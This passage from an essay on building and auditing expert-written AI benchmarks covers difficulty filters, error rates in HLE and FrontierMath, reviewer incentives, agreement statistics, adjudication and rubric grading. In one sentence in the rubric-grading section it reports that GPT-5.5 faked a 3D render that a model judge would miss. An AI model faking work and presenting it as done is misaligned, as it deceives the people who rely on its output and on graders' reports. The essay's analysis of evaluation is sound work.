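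HLE's numbers give a rough idea of the size of the effect. About 19% of attempts passed the filter. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed, 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have had wrong answers. The 27% is probably too high, because repeated attempts at the same question make the pass rate look lower than it was.

Reviewers can offset the filter's effect only if they reject wrong questions at a higher rate than sound ones. Discarding half the submissions as dull or badly formatted doesn't change the proportion of wrong questions. The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong to sound questions by 1/(1 − *s*), so to restore the original ratio while keeping every sound question, reviewers would have to catch a share *s* of the wrong ones. If *s* is 90%, that would be difficult for a reviewer who may stop after five minutes.

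### When the assumptions fail

Models sometimes match an author's wrong answer, usually because they share the misconception. If this happens for a fifth of the questions with wrong answers, the 34.5% falls to 29.6%. The filter helps somewhat here because it removes errors that a later comparison with a model would miss.

Sound questions can also survive by accident. A model may answer correctly on one run and not on the next, or the judging software may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. HLE's organisers knew about the second problem and asked reviewers to double-check that the models had been wrong. Each sound question that survives this way lowers the share of wrong ones but makes the benchmark easier than intended.

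The formula treats *e* as fixed, but the filter may change it. An author who sees several models agree on a different answer has a reason to recheck his calculation, and a careful author will find some mistakes this way. Another author may keep rewording a question until the models fail, and the filter will accept it whether the rewording made it harder or only more ambiguous.

Finally, hard questions probably contain more mistakes to begin with. Imagine 800 routine questions, of which 16 are wrong, and 200 hard ones, of which 34 are wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. Suppose models solve all the sound routine questions and none of the hard ones. Removing the questions they solve leaves the 200 hard questions and the 16 faulty routine ones, and 50 of these 216 (23%) are wrong. A team that simply asked for hard questions and used no filter would still have an error rate of 17%, so most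 of the increase comes from selecting hard questions.

### Why the designers filtered anyway

By the time of HLE, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions used in the first sandwiching trial, so its scores no longer distinguished between them. Selecting questions that the models of the day got wrong left plenty of room for improvement. The filter also took almost no expert time, and without it the reviewers would have faced several times as many submissions.

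When the organisers tested the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, although the benchmark consisted largely of questions that both models had already failed. The organisers attributed these scores to random variation between runs and to lucky guesses, and warned that small differences near zero mean little. They considered removing the questions that the models had now answered correctly, but decided to keep them. Keeping them was also sensible because testing every question repeatedly, and dropping it after a single correct answer, would have raised *s* and with it the share of wrong answers.

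A filter also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used in the filter, scored 8.5% on HLE's text questions, against 7.8% for o1. This doesn't show that R1 was the better model, since the organisers had selected the questions partly because o1 failed to answer them.

### Repairs after release

Wrong reference answers have little visible effect when the best model scores 8%. They matter more as scores rise, because even a model that answered every question correctly could not score 100%. The highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8%.

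HLE was first released with 2,700 public questions. Since the reviewers had not verified every rationale, the organisers invited the public to report wrong answers and serious mistakes in the wording. The organisers checked each report and consulted the question's author where appropriate. The programme ended on 21 March 2025. By 3 April, the organisers had removed the questions with confirmed errors, replaced some of them from a reserve of good questions, and finalised the public set at 2,500.

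They also recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, with no five-minute limit. If a student disagreed with the reference answer, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they reached a consensus. Phan and colleagues list this work among the repairs made after release, but the *Nature* version dates it before release and describes two samples of 200 questions each.

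The organisers used the first sample to find out what faulty questions had in common. Warning signs included open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounded numbers, and authors whose other submissions reviewers had mostly rejected. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems and then drew the second sample, which had a final disagreement rate of 15.4%. An author's record within the project was therefore useful evidence of a question's quality, even though the organisers had known the author's institution from the beginning.

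The organisers' remaining repair was to remove questions that anyone could look up. They asked models with web search to answer the questions, picked out those that the models got right only with search, and removed the ones whose answers a person could easily find. Scores hardly changed. The removed questions were among the most reliable in the set, because an author's answer is very probably right if a search turns up the same one. Removing them therefore slightly raises the share of wrong questions. For example, if 405 of 2,700 questions (15%) were wrong and the organisers removed 200 sound ones, the share would rise to 16.2%.

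The same caution applies to HLE-Rolling, a version that the organisers keep updating. According to Scale Labs, internal checks and feedback from outside experts improved it over the past year, which should have removed many errors. But in the release of 17 September 2026, the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their reserve. If "easy" means that current models agree with the reference answer, the organisers filtered the questions for difficulty a second time, using much stronger models than in the first round.

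### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI contracted some of the writers for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, instead of relying on an open competition. Its job listing *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* offered up to three writers $2,000 a month for original problems whose answers were nowhere on the internet. The writers also had to review one another's problems for originality, difficulty and correctness. At HLE, checking correctness was hardly an explicit part of the reviewer's job.

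It was a demanding job, however. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch added a prize for difficulty to Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that mathematicians received $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. They had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and discuss the problems only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and learned the questions. Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia brought a problem he considered suitable for a good doctoral student and watched the model solve it in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems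 that the model could not solve.

In its announcement of the meeting, Epoch AI asked participants to prepare a problem that relied on a technique from their own research. They were to work with colleagues in the nearest field to make it harder for AI. Judges from several areas of mathematics would then assess the problems in their own areas. This is closer to proper refereeing than anything in HLE's review, but the judges' award for the best problem depended partly on how long they expected it to resist AI, as well as on its quality.

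Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the problems and all but 50 of their solutions. Many of the question writers had not known this, and Epoch said it should have told them.

Keeping the problems private protects them from ending up in training data, but it also prevents the public from reporting mistakes, as it could with HLE. Most of the published corrections came later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a fault in its grading software, and five versions of OpenAI's models turned out to have answered it correctly. The other had a faulty problem statement. Epoch also found that it had misstated one of its few public problems and had marked several models wrong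 for correctly answering the question as written.

In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected benchmark came out on 12 June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
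| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4 (38%) as in the other tiers (43%), so there is no sign that the prize for defeating a model led to more errors. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the comparison is weak. Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others, which suggests that the Tier 4 errors were much harder to repair.

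The 42% and HLE's 15.4% are not a fair measure of which project was more careful, because Epoch's review covered the whole benchmark and used far better models than existed when the students audited HLE. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and many were evidently fixable. Still, the corrections show that regular pay and review by fellow specialists are not enough to keep errors out of problems this long. All the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar, so the errors had mostly lowered everyone's score.

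### What each form of payment encourages

Writers paid by the hour gain nothing from a wrong answer, and can admit doubts about a question without losing money. Mercor, for example, advertises $72 to $80 an hour for writing and reviewing mathematics problems. But strong contributors may be promoted for throughput as well as quality, which gives writers a reason not to work too slowly. The client also pays for the time spent on questions it doesn't end up using.

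Payment per accepted item moves that cost to the writer. In *IMO Experts*, Mercor pays for each problem or review it accepts, at a rate that depends on difficulty, solution quality and efficiency. *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark* sets pay by tier, with a "Challenge" tier for problems it describes as beyond current AI. Such schemes give writers a strong reason to learn what gets accepted.

Combined with a difficulty filter, this can reward mistakes even if every writer is honest. Suppose models solve a share *s* of sound questions, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong questions that reach them and treat all other questions alike. A sound question passes the filter with probability 1 − *s*, and a wrong one passes review with probability 1 − *c*. If models solve 90% of sound questions and reviewers catch half the wrong ones, a wrong question is five times as likely to earn money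 as a sound one. Review cancels this advantage only when *c* reaches *s*. Below that point, careless writers would earn more than careful ones and be more likely to stay.

HLE awarded prizes for difficulty, and the larger ones were worth ten times the smaller ones. This gave contributors a reason to spend a week on one exceptional problem instead of an afternoon on each of five ordinary ones. It also meant that an author who discovered a mistake stood to lose more money by withdrawing the question. A project could reduce the temptation to leave a flawed question in by holding back part of the prize until somebody else had solved it independently.

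Reviewers could receive a bonus for each confirmed error. HLE's organisers called their error-report programme a "bug bounty", after the rewards that software companies pay for reports of security flaws, but it started only after release. A bonus would have to be large to replace ordinary pay. A reviewer who spends two hours on each question and finds an error in one of every ten would need $1,700 per error to earn $85 an hour. Reviewers would also look for mistakes where they are easiest to find, and might dispute sound answers in the hope of a payment. A question's author could plant an error for a friend to find. It is safer to pay reviewers for their time, add a modest bonus and have someone else decide which errors are real.

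Offering authorship costs the organisers nothing and attracts people with secure salaries. At HLE, one accepted question was enough to earn authorship, so the offer gave nobody a reason to write many poor ones. Being named should also encourage care, though less on a paper with about a thousand authors than on *CMT-Benchmark*, which has nineteen.

| Reward | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
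| Hourly pay | Time to check, and no loss from admitting doubt | Cost of slow or abandoned work; pressure for throughput |
| Pay per accepted item | The client pays only for usable questions | Wrong answers earn money if they pass the checks |
| Prize for difficulty | Effort goes into exceptional problems | Authors have more to lose by withdrawing a faulty question |
| Bonus for finding errors | Reviewers have a reason to read closely | False alarms, easy targets and collusion |
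| Authorship | Reaches academics, and leaves a name to contact | Little appeal outside research; diluted among many authors |

Designers can also stop paying experts for making a model fail. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, mathematicians contribute research problems because the answers would matter to them, and Epoch does not select the problems for being hard for AI. The contributors estimate how many people have seriously tried each problem, from a handful to as many as 100, and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. The time estimates range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. A quick solution by a model doesn't disqualify a problem, so contributors gain nothing by wording one badly.

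## When experts disagree

Reviewers who check a question properly will sometimes reject its reference answer, and somebody then has to decide who is right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students reviewed failed model answers to decide whether the question, the grading or the model was at fault. Pairs of students reviewed 196 cases and disagreed on 56. A third review settled each disagreement, but this approach won't always be suitable because experts disagree for different reasons.

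### Four causes

Suppose a gastroenterologist rejects the reference answer to the diet question about pancreatic cancer. She may have made a mistake, such as missing that the patient is losing weight. The easiest remedy is to tell her that another expert disagrees and let her look again. If she stands by her verdict, a third expert who hasn't seen either opinion can usually settle the disagreement.

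Experts who make individual mistakes tend to choose different wrong answers, but they should converge on an option that is as good as the reference answer. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, used this difference to tell mistakes from faulty questions. Eight chemists answered 600 multiple-choice questions without seeing the papers behind them. They averaged 73.3% correct, but at least five of the eight chose the reference answer on 94% of the questions. Two or three chemists were wrong on 414 questions, and on 321 of these (77.5%) they chose different wrong options. Two people guessing among three wrong options would differ two-thirds of the time. The other 93 of the 414 questions are the ones to reread, although the chemists who missed them may have agreed by chance or because they shared a misconception.

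The gastroenterologist may instead have read the question differently. If she pictured a patient who has no enzymes yet, for whom a fatty meal would be painful, her answer may be reasonable. Adding reviewers won't resolve an ambiguous question, since their votes only show how many people read it each way. The author has to rewrite the question, and the reviewers have to review it again, because their earlier verdicts were about a different question.

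An expert who disagrees with the others may know something they don't. In that case a vote does harm, because two generalists who share a common but mistaken belief about fat will outvote one pancreatic specialist. The remedy is to have all the experts show their evidence and then reconsider.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to judge claims in AI-written research reports, on topics where each specialist had published as first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, and four out of five tests contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. In later rounds, an AI agent whose verdict differed from the current one had to submit evidence, which the specialist compared with the existing rationale. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%. Some of the improvement came from the agents, which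 got stronger from round to round. Still, the same specialists did much better when they weighed two arguments than when they had to find all the evidence themselves.

Finally, the field may be divided, in which case consulting a third expert only shows which side that expert takes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a benchmark on news and politics in which senior experts settled disagreements so that every item had a single label. It also notes that another panel of equally qualified people might have chosen different labels. Benchmarks with one reference answer per question should leave out questions that specialists are still arguing about, but those with a rubric can keep them and give credit for describing the dispute.

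It isn't always obvious which cause is at work. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recheck of HLE led by Alibaba, discusses a question on speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another checks it. The checking model accepts a drafted word with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the checking and drafting models, respectively, give the word. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. In theory *p* equals *q*, so the rate is exactly 1. The reference answer was "less than 1", because real chips use different routines for drafting and checking, which round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues classed this as wrong and changed it to 1. An engineer could reply that the original answer describes real machines correctly. On that view the question is ambiguous, and adding "in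 exact arithmetic" would resolve the ambiguity.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 questions. They both accept 80, both reject 6 and disagree on the other 14, with each reviewer accepting 7 that the other rejects.

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
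| Reviewer A accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 86%, which sounds good. But two reviewers who each accepted 87 questions at random, without reading any of them, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

*P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance. Here both reviewers would accept a question by chance with probability 0.87 × 0.87 and reject it with probability 0.13 × 0.13, so *P*e is 0.774. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

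Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the same reviewers had jointly accepted 43 questions and jointly rejected 43, they would still have agreed on 86%, but kappa would have been 0.72. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all of them. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the verdicts without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

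Benchmark reviews usually resemble the dogs' left eyes, since most questions pass. But the low kappa also partly reflects real disagreement. In the example with 100 questions, when one reviewer rejects a question, the other agrees only 6 times out of 13. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each verdict, which here gives 92% for acceptances and 46% for rejections. A team that wants to find bad questions needs the figure for rejections. It should also report the margin of error. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.38 runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.68, so the usual labels such as "fair" or "good" agreement add little.

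Neither statistic measures accuracy. Two reviewers who both believe that these patients should avoid fat will agree perfectly on the diet question. Huang and colleagues object for the same reason to the common practice of treating experts' agreement as evidence that their labels are correct.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A team that knows how reliable each reviewer is can give the better ones more weight. Hidden questions can measure reliability, but only where the team already has the answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate each person's error rates from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene had in mind medical records, where several people record facts about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

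*DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people's facial expressions, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Use everybody's verdicts to guess the correct label for each item.
2. Compare each person's verdicts with these guesses and calculate that person's error rates.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

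This looks circular, but a simplified version with three reviewers shows why it can work. Suppose each question is either sound or faulty, the reviewers make mistakes independently, and each is as accurate on faulty questions as on sound ones. Two reviewers with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is *P* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). This rearranges to

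2*P* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Three reviewers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If Reviewers A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides (2 × agreement rate − 1) are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For A, (2*a* − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. This method doesn't require knowing any correct answers, but it assumes that the reviewers are right more often than wrong.

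Now suppose A is a pancreatic specialist who is right 90% of the time, while B and C are generalists who are each right 70% of the time. B and C trained together, so they make almost the same mistakes and agree with each other on 94% of questions. Each agrees with A on 66%.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 67% |
| Reviewer B | 70% | 97% |
| Reviewer C | 70% | 97% |

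The equations treat the generalists' agreement as evidence of skill, so the best reviewer now gets the lowest rating. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels". In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved that when a hidden common factor influences everyone's verdicts, methods that assume independence can remain worse than the best possible rule, however many judges there are.

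In practice the damage may be much smaller than in this example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the verdicts of nine AI models whose errors overlapped heavily. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time and a majority vote 72.0%. On another dataset, Dawid-Skene did slightly better. Each model had judged many items, whereas human experts usually review far fewer, so the method's estimates would be rough even without shared errors.

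The method also can't detect a dispute between two schools of thought, since it would rate members of the larger school as more reliable. A team that uses it should therefore include some hidden questions that people with a common misconception would get wrong, and check whether the people it rates highly answer them correctly.

### Decision rules

Most teams use a simpler rule, such as flagging a question if any reviewer rejects it, or if most do. Suppose three independent reviewers check every question and each wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. All three accept a sound question with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so flagging on any rejection flags 27.1% of sound questions. The majority rule flags a sound question only if at least two reviewers wrongly reject it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

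In exchange, the majority rule lets more wrong answers through. If each reviewer overlooks 40% of wrong answers, all three will overlook a given one 6.4% of the time, but at least two will overlook it 35.2% of the time. The table shows the results of the rules for 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong reference answers.

| Rule for flagging | Sound questions flagged (of 900) | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Wrong answers let through | Reported disagreement rate |
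|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer rejects | 244 | 94 | 6 | 34% |
| A majority rejects | 25 | 65 | 35 | 9% |
| All three reject | 1 | 22 | 78 | 2% |

The same set of reviewer verdicts produces a disagreement rate of 34%, 9% or 2%, depending on the rule for counting a disagreement. The majority rule's 9% is close to the true error rate of 10% only because the 25 sound questions it flags nearly offset the 35 wrong answers it misses. A disagreement rate therefore means little unless the team also states its rule.

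The best rule depends on what happens to a flagged question. If the team deletes it, flagging whenever any reviewer dissents would remove over a quarter of the sound questions, probably the hardest ones, since reviewers make more mistakes on those. If an adjudicator examines it, the team can flag more. At two hours and $170 per adjudication, the any-dissent rule costs about $42,000 more than the majority rule and finds 29 more wrong answers, at about $1,450 each.

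Shared mistakes bring the rules closer together. If the three reviewers always made the same errors, every rule would flag the same questions.

### Adjudication

*HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models choose what a given character would do. A separate team of four experts audited 176 of its multiple-choice questions. Three of them answered the questions without seeing the key. All three chose the reference answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A majority rule would have flagged none of these, but the team sent all 19 to the fourth expert, who upheld every reference answer.

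The pattern of dissents looks like ordinary slips. Experts dissented in 19 of 528 individual verdicts (3.6%). If the dissents were independent, we would expect about 18 questions with one dissent and fewer than one with two. But the fourth expert knew which option was the reference answer while judging whether it was acceptable, so the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. A better procedure would show the adjudicator the two competing answers and the reasons for each, without revealing which one the benchmark uses.

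Teams can also use disagreements to improve their instructions. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests AI knowledge of British public health guidance, estimated how many of its questions were invalid or ambiguous. This was partly subjective, because a well-written wrong option can be so close to the truth that it's equally valid. Pairs of reviewers first checked 150 questions, and the whole group discussed every discrepancy and agreed on a final verdict. The same reviewers then checked the remaining 650 alone. This gave them a common standard without needing pairs to check every question. However, nobody would notice an individual reviewer's mistake in the larger batch, and any misconception the group had agreed on would carry over into it.

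Whatever the procedure, the adjudicator should record why the experts disagreed as well as the verdict. If one reviewer misread the units, no further action is needed, but if the answer depends on the patient's age, the question needs rewriting.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions, many of which it had found puzzling. It used its own literature-search tools and a panel of biologists and chemists, who examined the reference answers and their rationales. FutureHouse found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the reference answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) shared the result on the discussion forum LessWrong.

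FutureHouse blamed the five-minute rule for reviewers and the incentive to defeat the models. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. The 3.7-point margin accounts for sampling error but not for papers that the agent misread or that are themselves wrong.

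By September, Phan and colleagues had revised their paper in response. For the whole public set, they gave the 15.4% disagreement rate from the student audit. They also ran a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found a rate of about 18%. They argued that this was normal for expert-level benchmarks, and pointed out that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. The rate would have been 25% if they had flagged a question whenever even one expert dissented, which they considered close to FutureHouse's approach.

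So the choice of rule explains about seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29%. The rest is small enough to come from sampling error and differences in coverage, since one audit included health questions and the other left out questions with images. FutureHouse also asked whether published evidence contradicted an answer, while HLE's organisers asked whether experts rejected it. The two sides agreed more about the quality of the questions than the headlines suggest.

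The comparison also shows that individual reviewers' mistakes can't explain most of the disputed questions. Suppose three reviewers check a set of faultless questions and make independent mistakes, often enough that 25% of the questions draw at least one objection. Only about 2.4% would draw objections from a majority. HLE's stricter rule still flagged 18%, so in most cases the dissenting reviewers must have had a common reason to object. The reference answer may have been wrong, the question may have been unclear, or the reviewers may all have lacked something the question's author knew.

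The comparison with physicians is also a weak defence. Doctors may reasonably disagree about how to treat a complicated patient, but HLE's reviewers had instructions to look for questions with one objectively correct answer. A question on which well-informed experts reasonably disagree does not meet that standard, even if nobody has made a mistake.

### Answers from unpublished experience

Phan and colleagues' more interesting defence was that a question's author may know things that have not been published. HLE's rules allowed questions based on unpublished research, and its organisers wanted knowledge that people gain by working in a laboratory. A chemist may know from years of laboratory work that a reaction fails in a certain solvent, though no journal has reported it. A literature-search agent would find nothing to support her answer, and a reviewer from another laboratory might reject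 it.

This certainly happens, but it explains why an answer lacks published support much better than it explains why published work contradicts the answer, and FutureHouse counted contradictions. Its published examples don't fit the defence well. One question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after opening, and gave one hour as the answer. The question writer's rationale relied on a published pharmaceutical standard. FutureHouse read the standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and saying that the contents of ampules should be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. This disagreement doesn't involve unpublished experience, and anyone can settle it by reading the standard.

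Another question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. Theorists predict it would be a solid, and published tables of the noble gases in terrestrial matter omit it. The correct answer depends on what the author meant by "gas" and "terrestrial matter", which no laboratory result could resolve.

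The third example is more favourable to HLE. The reference answer was that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feed on nectar, and the question's author wrote in the rationale that several papers had recorded this. FutureHouse couldn't find those papers. That doesn't prove the answer wrong, and an entomologist may have seen a snakefly at a flower, but since the author claimed published support, the obvious remedy is to ask for the references. FutureHouse chose these three examples, so they may not be typical of the rest.

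Zhai and colleagues ran a broader test, rechecking all 2,500 questions with outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models, and a final decision by their own specialists. They could label an answer valid, invalid or uncertain. If many biology answers rested on private knowledge, the experts should often have been unable to decide. But among the biology and medicine questions that failed the initial check, which could happen for other reasons such as a bad rationale, they judged 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid, leaving only about 3% uncertain. In physics and engineering, about two-thirds or more of the answers were uncertain. Of the faults Zhai and colleagues classified in the biology and medicine answers they revised, 97.2% were incorrect answers rather than incomplete or ambiguous ones.

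This weakens the defence but doesn't refute it. If an answer contradicts the literature because its author knows better, experts who rely on the literature would simply think it was wrong. The AI models would make this problem worse, since they too were trained mostly on published text. Zhai and colleagues also work for a company whose models compete on HLE, although the corrections raised every tested model's score.

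In the student audit, authors could defend their answers in discussion, which gave them a better chance to use what they knew, but the disagreement rate was still 15.4%. Unpublished experience may justify the answers to some questions, but given this result, it is unlikely to explain most of the 18%. The audit covered every subject, though, and biology may differ.

Even a correct answer of this kind causes trouble in a benchmark. HLE's abstract describes its answers as "easily verifiable", but only the contributor can confirm an answer like this. A reader can't tell whether the bench chemist is right, and a model that repeats the published consensus is marked wrong either way. The organisers could have asked contributors to say at submission whether an answer depended on unpublished work and, if so, to attach a laboratory record or name a colleague who had seen the result. Without such evidence,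 the question belongs in a category like the one Zhai and colleagues created for 689 questions they could not settle, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

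## Experts grading work that has no single right answer

Much professional work can't have a reference answer. Ten dietitians could write ten different letters to the same pancreatic cancer patient, all giving sound advice. Experts therefore have to judge how good the work is, which research teams usually organise in one of two ways. In rubric grading, experts write a rubric in advance, and a person or a model applies it. In blind comparison, experts choose the better piece from unlabelled human and AI work.

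### Scoring by rubric

To make a rubric, an expert writes separate statements about the answer that a reader can mark true or false. She gives each statement points, using negative points for anything that would do harm. A second expert reviews the list, then both try it on a few real answers and reword any statement they mark differently. A grader can then score a new answer by checking each statement, adding up the points and dividing by the highest possible total.

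In a hypothetical case, a man with pancreatic cancer tells a model that he is losing weight and gets cramps after rich meals, and asks what to eat. The model tells him to eat small meals often. It says he doesn't need to avoid fat, and suggests asking his nurse whether his enzyme dose is high enough for richer meals. It then recommends low-fat yoghurt as a snack. The invented rubric below includes the score for this answer.

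| Criterion | Points available | Points given |
|---|---|---|
| Says that he does not have to give up fat | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests asking his medical team about enzymes or their dose | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends small, frequent meals | 3 | 3 |
| Tells him to report further weight loss | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends low-fat or diet products | −5 | −5 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The answer scores 53%. A grader who thought one pot of yoghurt too trivial to count would have given 13 points, or 87%, so the experts should decide before grading starts whether a single product counts.

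The weights also matter. A worse answer might tell the man to avoid fat and buy low-fat products, but also to eat small meals and report further weight loss. It would score 3 + 2 − 5 = 0. If every criterion were worth one point, it would get one point out of four, or 25%, against 50% for the first answer. Advice that could speed up his weight loss would then get half the score of mostly sensible advice, when it should get zero.

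Most of the expertise goes into writing the rubric, so the grader needs less of it, and the rubric can be reused with little further expert time. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, practising accountants wrote the APEX-Accounting rubrics for 100 tasks, such as reconciliations and audit workpapers, and a language model applies them criterion by criterion. Each model under test attempts every task four times. If an accountant spent an hour grading each of the 400 attempts, grading one model would take ten weeks of full-time work.

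A team that uses a model as the grader has to decide how to present the rubric to it. RAND tested five methods, including a single overall rubric and one that splits the judgement into separate criteria. Separate verdicts let experts check whether the model was right about one criterion without grading the whole answer again.

Model graders can't check some criteria, however they are worded. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render that GPT-5.5 faked. A judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry to catch the fake, and a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. Model judges are therefore weakest on the tasks that models do badly, which are also the tasks where a grader is most needed.

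A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of. The man's enzymes work only when taken with food, but if the model had told him to take them two hours before eating, it would have lost no points under the criteria in the table. A clinician reading the answer would have noticed the mistake. The writers could add a criterion for "any other harmful advice", but then the grader would have to be an expert again.

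Experts can also become stricter or more lenient as they grade. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes how one judge graded eight reports for an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. Although he had written down his criteria beforehand, a script he used to check himself showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This evidence comes from only one judge and eight reports, but the remedy takes little effort. Graders can mark every answer on one criterion before starting the next, and take the answers in a different order each time.

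### Comparing work without labels

When an expert compares two pieces of work side by side, a general change in the expert's strictness affects both equally. Comparison also lets experts respond to qualities that are hard to list, such as whether a report is easy to follow.

The largest trial of this method is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and commercial property. Each task consists of a request, usually some files to work from, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. The researchers published 220 of the tasks, and the experts estimated that half of these would take a professional five hours or more.

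Contributors needed at least four years' experience in their occupation (they averaged 14) and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training. Fewer than one applicant in ten went on to contribute tasks. This process combined credentials with some testing, but the quiz probably measured contributors' understanding of the project more than their skill in the occupation.

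Models screened each submission for obvious faults, such as a missing file or a task that looked like five minutes' work, but the experts could ignore their comments. The task then went through at least three human reviews:

1. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements.
2. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it represented the job, and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
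3. Another expert sent comments back to the author until the task was good enough.

Each task received five reviews on average, and most reviewers had started as task writers. OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks, promoted the people whose work was consistently good, and trained the best of them to find more reviewers. This method selects people by their actual work, which is better evidence than a CV. But the researchers were like Goldman's novice when they judged a nurse's or a lawyer's task. Also, someone who writes good tasks may not be good at finding faults in other people's.

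The researchers recruited additional experts from each occupation to do the grading. Each grader received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model and 13,860 for all seven models. At one hour per comparison and $85 an hour, the grading would cost about $1.2 million, though graders who ranked several deliverables at once would have needed less time.

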